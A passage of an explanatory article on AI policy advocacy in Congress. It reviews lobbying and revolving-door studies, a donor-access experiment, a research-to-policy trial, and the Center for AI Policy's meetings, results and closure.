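CeSIA's head cites figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and industry groups had 84 of them, civil society had 12 and academics had one.

Election money doesn't depend on personal trust. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and dark money groups don't disclose their donors. A member of Congress can worry about what such a group might do in the next race without having met the people who fund it.

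But the money didn't reliably win races. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, and so did the groups' biggest general election bet, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the groups had changed tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, would rather Congress hired its own experts. He thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot also says government needs this expertise permanently in-house, and that fellowships are too small to provide it.

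In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports over 23 years at the request of committee chairs. A politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved the reports. They were long and written by experts, much like white papers, but a staffer could have some confidence in them without knowing the author. Congress nevertheless abolished the office in the 1990s, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. Since 2019 a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken on some of the work. The team, which Kosar calls "better than nothing", has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100.

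The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. That is close to what Meta and Google together spent on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy, thinks a replacement would cost closer to $100 million. Congress still couldn't match the salaries at AI companies, and Kosar doesn't expect it to attract people at the cutting edge. He would settle for people who know much more than the average legislator and can point out what lobbyists have left out. Congress could afford them, but voters tend to think it already has too many staff, and few members want to argue for more.

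## What studies of Congress and one AI group's record show

Most of the evidence so far comes from people describing their own work. Lobbying records offer a partial check, because a 1995 law makes lobbyists disclose what their clients pay them. Researchers have also run experiments on congressional offices. None of these studies is about AI, so this section also covers the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025 after about two years of lobbying Congress on AI risk.

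### Do clients pay for contacts or for expertise?

Staffers who become lobbyists often earn a lot. Critics say they are selling access to their old bosses, while the lobbyists say clients pay for their knowledge of policy and how government works. A former staffer usually has both, so high earnings alone don't show which one clients are paying for.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, addressed this by measuring how a lobbyist's revenue changes when their former boss leaves the Senate. The lobbyist still knows as much about tax law, but the former boss no longer has a vote. Revenue fell immediately by 24 percent and stayed lower, and the drop was larger for lobbyists who had worked for more senior senators. *"Revolving door" lobbyists* (2010), a column by the same economists about an earlier version of the study, put the loss at $177,000 a year for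 a typical lobbyist's practice.

The staffers' revenue dropped suddenly when their senator left. If weak senators had attracted weak staffers and both were already in decline, revenue should have fallen gradually. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), it also dropped in a small group of cases where the senator's exit was unexpected.

Some contacts are worth less than this. An earlier draft of the paper, *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found a similar effect for House members only if they were senior or sat on an important committee. According to LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*, the losses were largest for lobbyists tied to members of the "money committees", which handle taxes and spending. A connection made by interning for a first-term representative probably won't help much by itself.

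Ties to other staffers may be more relevant to a newcomer. The study in LegBranch's *Cashing In On Connections* counted how many of a lobbyist's former office colleagues still worked on the Hill during the lobbyist's first year of lobbying. Having 128 such ties rather than 70 predicted about $155,000 more in lobbying revenue, after controlling for factors such as job title. This is only a correlation, and people with more ties may also be better at the work in ways that job title doesn't capture.

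Knowing a senator also means knowing which arguments have already failed and which employers in the state will complain, and that knowledge loses its value too when the senator leaves. The Senate study therefore shows that clients pay for something besides general expertise, but it can't separate being trusted by an office from understanding it well. A former company executive who had hired lobbyists, commenting on a repost of the 2010 column, thought their real value was in knowing whom to talk to, and that a lobbyist who didn't know the right person could make do with knowing someone who did. The lobbyists in the study kept about three-quarters of their revenue after the senator left, so clients were also paying for a good deal besides ties to one senator.

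Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tried to measure contacts and expertise side by side, using records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. This measure is rough, and when they checked it against a newspaper's list of 21 people close to the Republican leader John Boehner, it identified about half of them. They counted a lobbyist as a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work each year was on the same issue, which is probably an even rougher measure.

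They then looked at politicians who changed committees. If a member moves from health care to defence, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health care should keep lobbying on health care, and one who sells access to that member should start lobbying on defence. Many lobbyists followed the politician. The overlap between a lobbyist's new issues and the politician's was between 17 and 77 percent higher when the two were connected, depending on the statistical controls. Specialists followed less, and lobbyists from the opposite party didn't follow at all.

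Expertise mattered as well. About 26 percent of the specialists connected to a politician came from the other party, compared with about 17 percent of the non-specialists. This difference is hard to explain if politicians only wanted to trade favours with friends, but it makes sense if they wanted information. Still, specialists from the other party made up less than 8 percent of the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59 percent.

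Clients paid 8 to 10 percent more for work that involved a lobbyist with a relevant connection, but only 3 to 5 percent more for work that involved a relevant specialist. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much each lobbyist added to the price, only the premium for connections remained.

This is good evidence that contacts are scarce, but weaker evidence that expertise is unimportant. When an issue became busy, non-specialists moved into it easily, and Bertrand and colleagues suggest that firms can bring in experts from industry or universities. A client may badly need a technical report but pay little for it because many people could write one, while a lobbyist whom the committee chair has trusted for ten years is harder to replace.

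In a 2006 speech that Bertrand and colleagues quote, Boehner defended such trust much as Kirshenbaum's staffers did. He said that without long-standing relationships, members couldn't tell honest lobbyists from the rest.

None of these figures measures influence on policy, because clients also pay lobbyists for meetings and news of what a committee is planning. Draca (2012) acknowledges in *The revolving door* that he and his colleagues have no direct evidence that clients got anything back, but argues that clients wouldn't be so eager to hire well-connected people unless they expected favourable legislation. That's reasonable, but their expectations can be wrong. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a later review of the research by Bombardini and Trebbi, still describes lobbying's effect on policy as a main unresolved problem.

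### What gets people a meeting?

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, sought support for a bill to ban a chemical. Kalla and Broockman (2016) turned its campaign into an experiment, described in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. The group emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored (formally signed on to) the bill. Each email asked for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of the group's local members.

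All of these people had given money to political campaigns. The emails to a random third of the offices called them "active political donors", and the emails to the rest called them "concerned constituents". No email claimed that they had given to the member of Congress being contacted, and the request was otherwise the same.

About half the offices agreed to a meeting whichever email they received. But offices that knew about the donations were more likely to offer a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, who runs the office. Eight of these 64 offices did so (12.5 percent), compared with three of the other 127 (2.4 percent). Because these counts are small, the true size of the gap is uncertain, although a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

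So donations can get people a meeting with someone senior without any personal relationship. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman point out that these were not wealthy donors whom the offices already knew. The constituents' results are more encouraging for a newcomer. Two emails from an organiser were enough to get them a meeting with somebody in more than half of the offices, which fits with Orpheus's success with a mass email ten years later. But the visitors lived nearby, and the emails presented them as part of the member's base. An AI researcher from another state usually has neither advantage.

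The experiment didn't include offices that heard about the visitors from a trusted colleague, so it can't show whether an introduction works better than a donation. It also provides very little evidence about influence. Only nine House members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several members whose offices never answered the emails eventually cosponsored it.

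### Does a relationship help research get used?

A trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration comes closer to testing the advice itself. The programme finds out what congressional offices are working on in child and family policy, prepares researchers to respond without taking sides, and keeps the two in contact. Crowley and Scott (2023) report in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* that they and their colleagues randomly assigned some congressional offices to the programme and compared them with offices outside it. They also ran a parallel trial on more than 200 researchers.

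Offices in the programme came to value research 7 percent more as a way of understanding problems, Crowley and Scott report in Issues in Science and Technology. These offices also introduced more bills that referred to research. The researchers who took part came to know more about policy and became more involved in it.

This is probably the best evidence that relationships help research reach legislation. The offices that got the contacts were chosen at random, so the difference can't simply be due to keen offices seeking out researchers. A programme arranged the contacts, so a researcher who arrives in Washington without a network may be able to use a programme's instead.

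Still, the effect on attitudes is modest and was measured from offices' own reports. Counting references to research in bills is a crude way to measure how much offices use research, because Akerlof and colleagues found that offices mostly cite science for positions they already hold. A bill that is introduced may also never pass.

The team was also testing its own programme, partly because, as they recall in Penn State's *Capital Building in black & white*, they were uncomfortable telling policymakers to rely on tested approaches while using an untested one themselves. In *Improving the Influence of Evidence*, Guillot-Wright and Oliver, who evaluated how the programme developed, want more evidence on how such relationships form and what they lead to.

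The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the relationship, since the offices also got research on questions they were already asking. Either the personal contact or the research might have achieved nothing alone. Separating their effects would require sending the same research to a second group of offices without the personal contact. The result also may not carry over to AI, because a neutral expert on child welfare asks much less of an office than an advocate who wants it to take on some of the richest companies in the world.

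### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy asked Congress to create a licensing system for AI, with independent auditors to evaluate models and emergency powers for the government. It also drafted more modest bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for advanced AI.

The center both built relationships and published written work. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, most of them in the second year. They also organised eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers, as well as happy hours and a day of demonstrations where researchers showed officials what AI systems could do. Their writing included a report for each briefing, 122 blog posts and more than 70 newsletters.

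The former staff member who described the change in press coverage also wrote about the center's work and closure, and said of its impact, "we don't really know". The center's clearest achievements were edits that three offices accepted to their draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. Several offices also invited the center to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen proposals. The center publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases.

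Other evidence is harder to interpret. The center endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, who later wrote to the heads of AI companies with pointed questions about their security commitments. His wording resembled the center's questionnaire for candidates. He may have got the idea from the center or already been worried about AI security, which would also explain why he filled in the questionnaire.

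This record shows that a new organisation with an unusual message can get many meetings, and that some offices will then let it change their bills. It can't show how much of this was due to the relationships rather than the quality of the edits, or what the three offices would have done without the center.

Three edits from 406 meetings is about one for every 135. Most of the meetings probably had other purposes, and one good clause in an important law could justify all of them despite the low rate. But the former staff member doesn't name any bill that became law with the center's edits in it. The account describes the center as set up for future impact, with relationships that would have helped at a critical moment. That may well be true, but any young advocacy group can say the same, including one that is making no progress.

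The center closed because it ran out of funding. Donors eagerly gave it six-figure sums in 2024, but funders widely rejected its requests in 2025. People familiar with the funders mostly blamed the center's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. The former staff member accepts much of this, but thinks that funders hold advocacy to too high a standard and favor research because many of them used to be researchers.

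This suggests that an advocacy group needs good relationships with its donors as well as with Congress, though it doesn't show whether congressional staffers trusted the center. The former staff member thinks the center should have been more involved with the effective altruism and LessWrong communities, where it might have heard funders' doubts early enough to answer them.

### Three researchers for every advocate

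Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, thinks the field has its priorities wrong. He estimates that AI governance has about three full-time researchers for every advocate, and he wants to reverse the ratio. His former colleague thinks the ratio is closer to five to one, and guesses that advocacy gets roughly $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year.

Green-Lowe argues that only Congress has the power to overrule the AI companies and make lasting decisions. Someone has to bring good ideas to Congress, because staffers have so little time for AI. His colleague adds that most governance research is several steps away from anything an office could introduce as a bill. If they are right, another paper will do little good until someone turns the existing ones into legislation and takes it to Congress.

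The lobbying studies partly support the advice, since clients paid more for contacts than for expertise. But those clients could easily buy expertise when they needed it. It's less clear that AI advocates can, because researchers still disagree about what a good AI law would require.

The ratio is also shaky. Some researchers at places like RAND spend part of their time talking to officials, and counting them as advocates would change the result. Even an accurate count wouldn't show that the next person hired should be an advocate, because that depends on what an extra advocate would achieve, which the center's record doesn't show. Green-Lowe ran an advocacy group that needed money, so he had an interest in the conclusion, although he may have started the group because he already believed it.

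Funders worry more that bad advocacy can do harm. A clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help pass a flawed law, whereas a useless paper mostly wastes its author's time. Congress fully repeals fewer than one law per two-year term on average. The former staff member shares the concern but replies that AI is becoming a political issue anyway, and that a bill can include an expiry date. The center worked with both parties to reduce the risk of partisanship.

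There is also a shortage of people to hire, and some commenters on the former staff member's account thought the real bottleneck was skilled advocates whom funders could trust. Most advocates in the field have more than ten years' experience, and few jobs let beginners gain experience. Reversing the ratio quickly would mean sending many inexperienced people into congressional offices, where some would make a bad first impression that reflected on other advocates. It would also mean hiring very fast, the mistake people most often blame for the center's problems.
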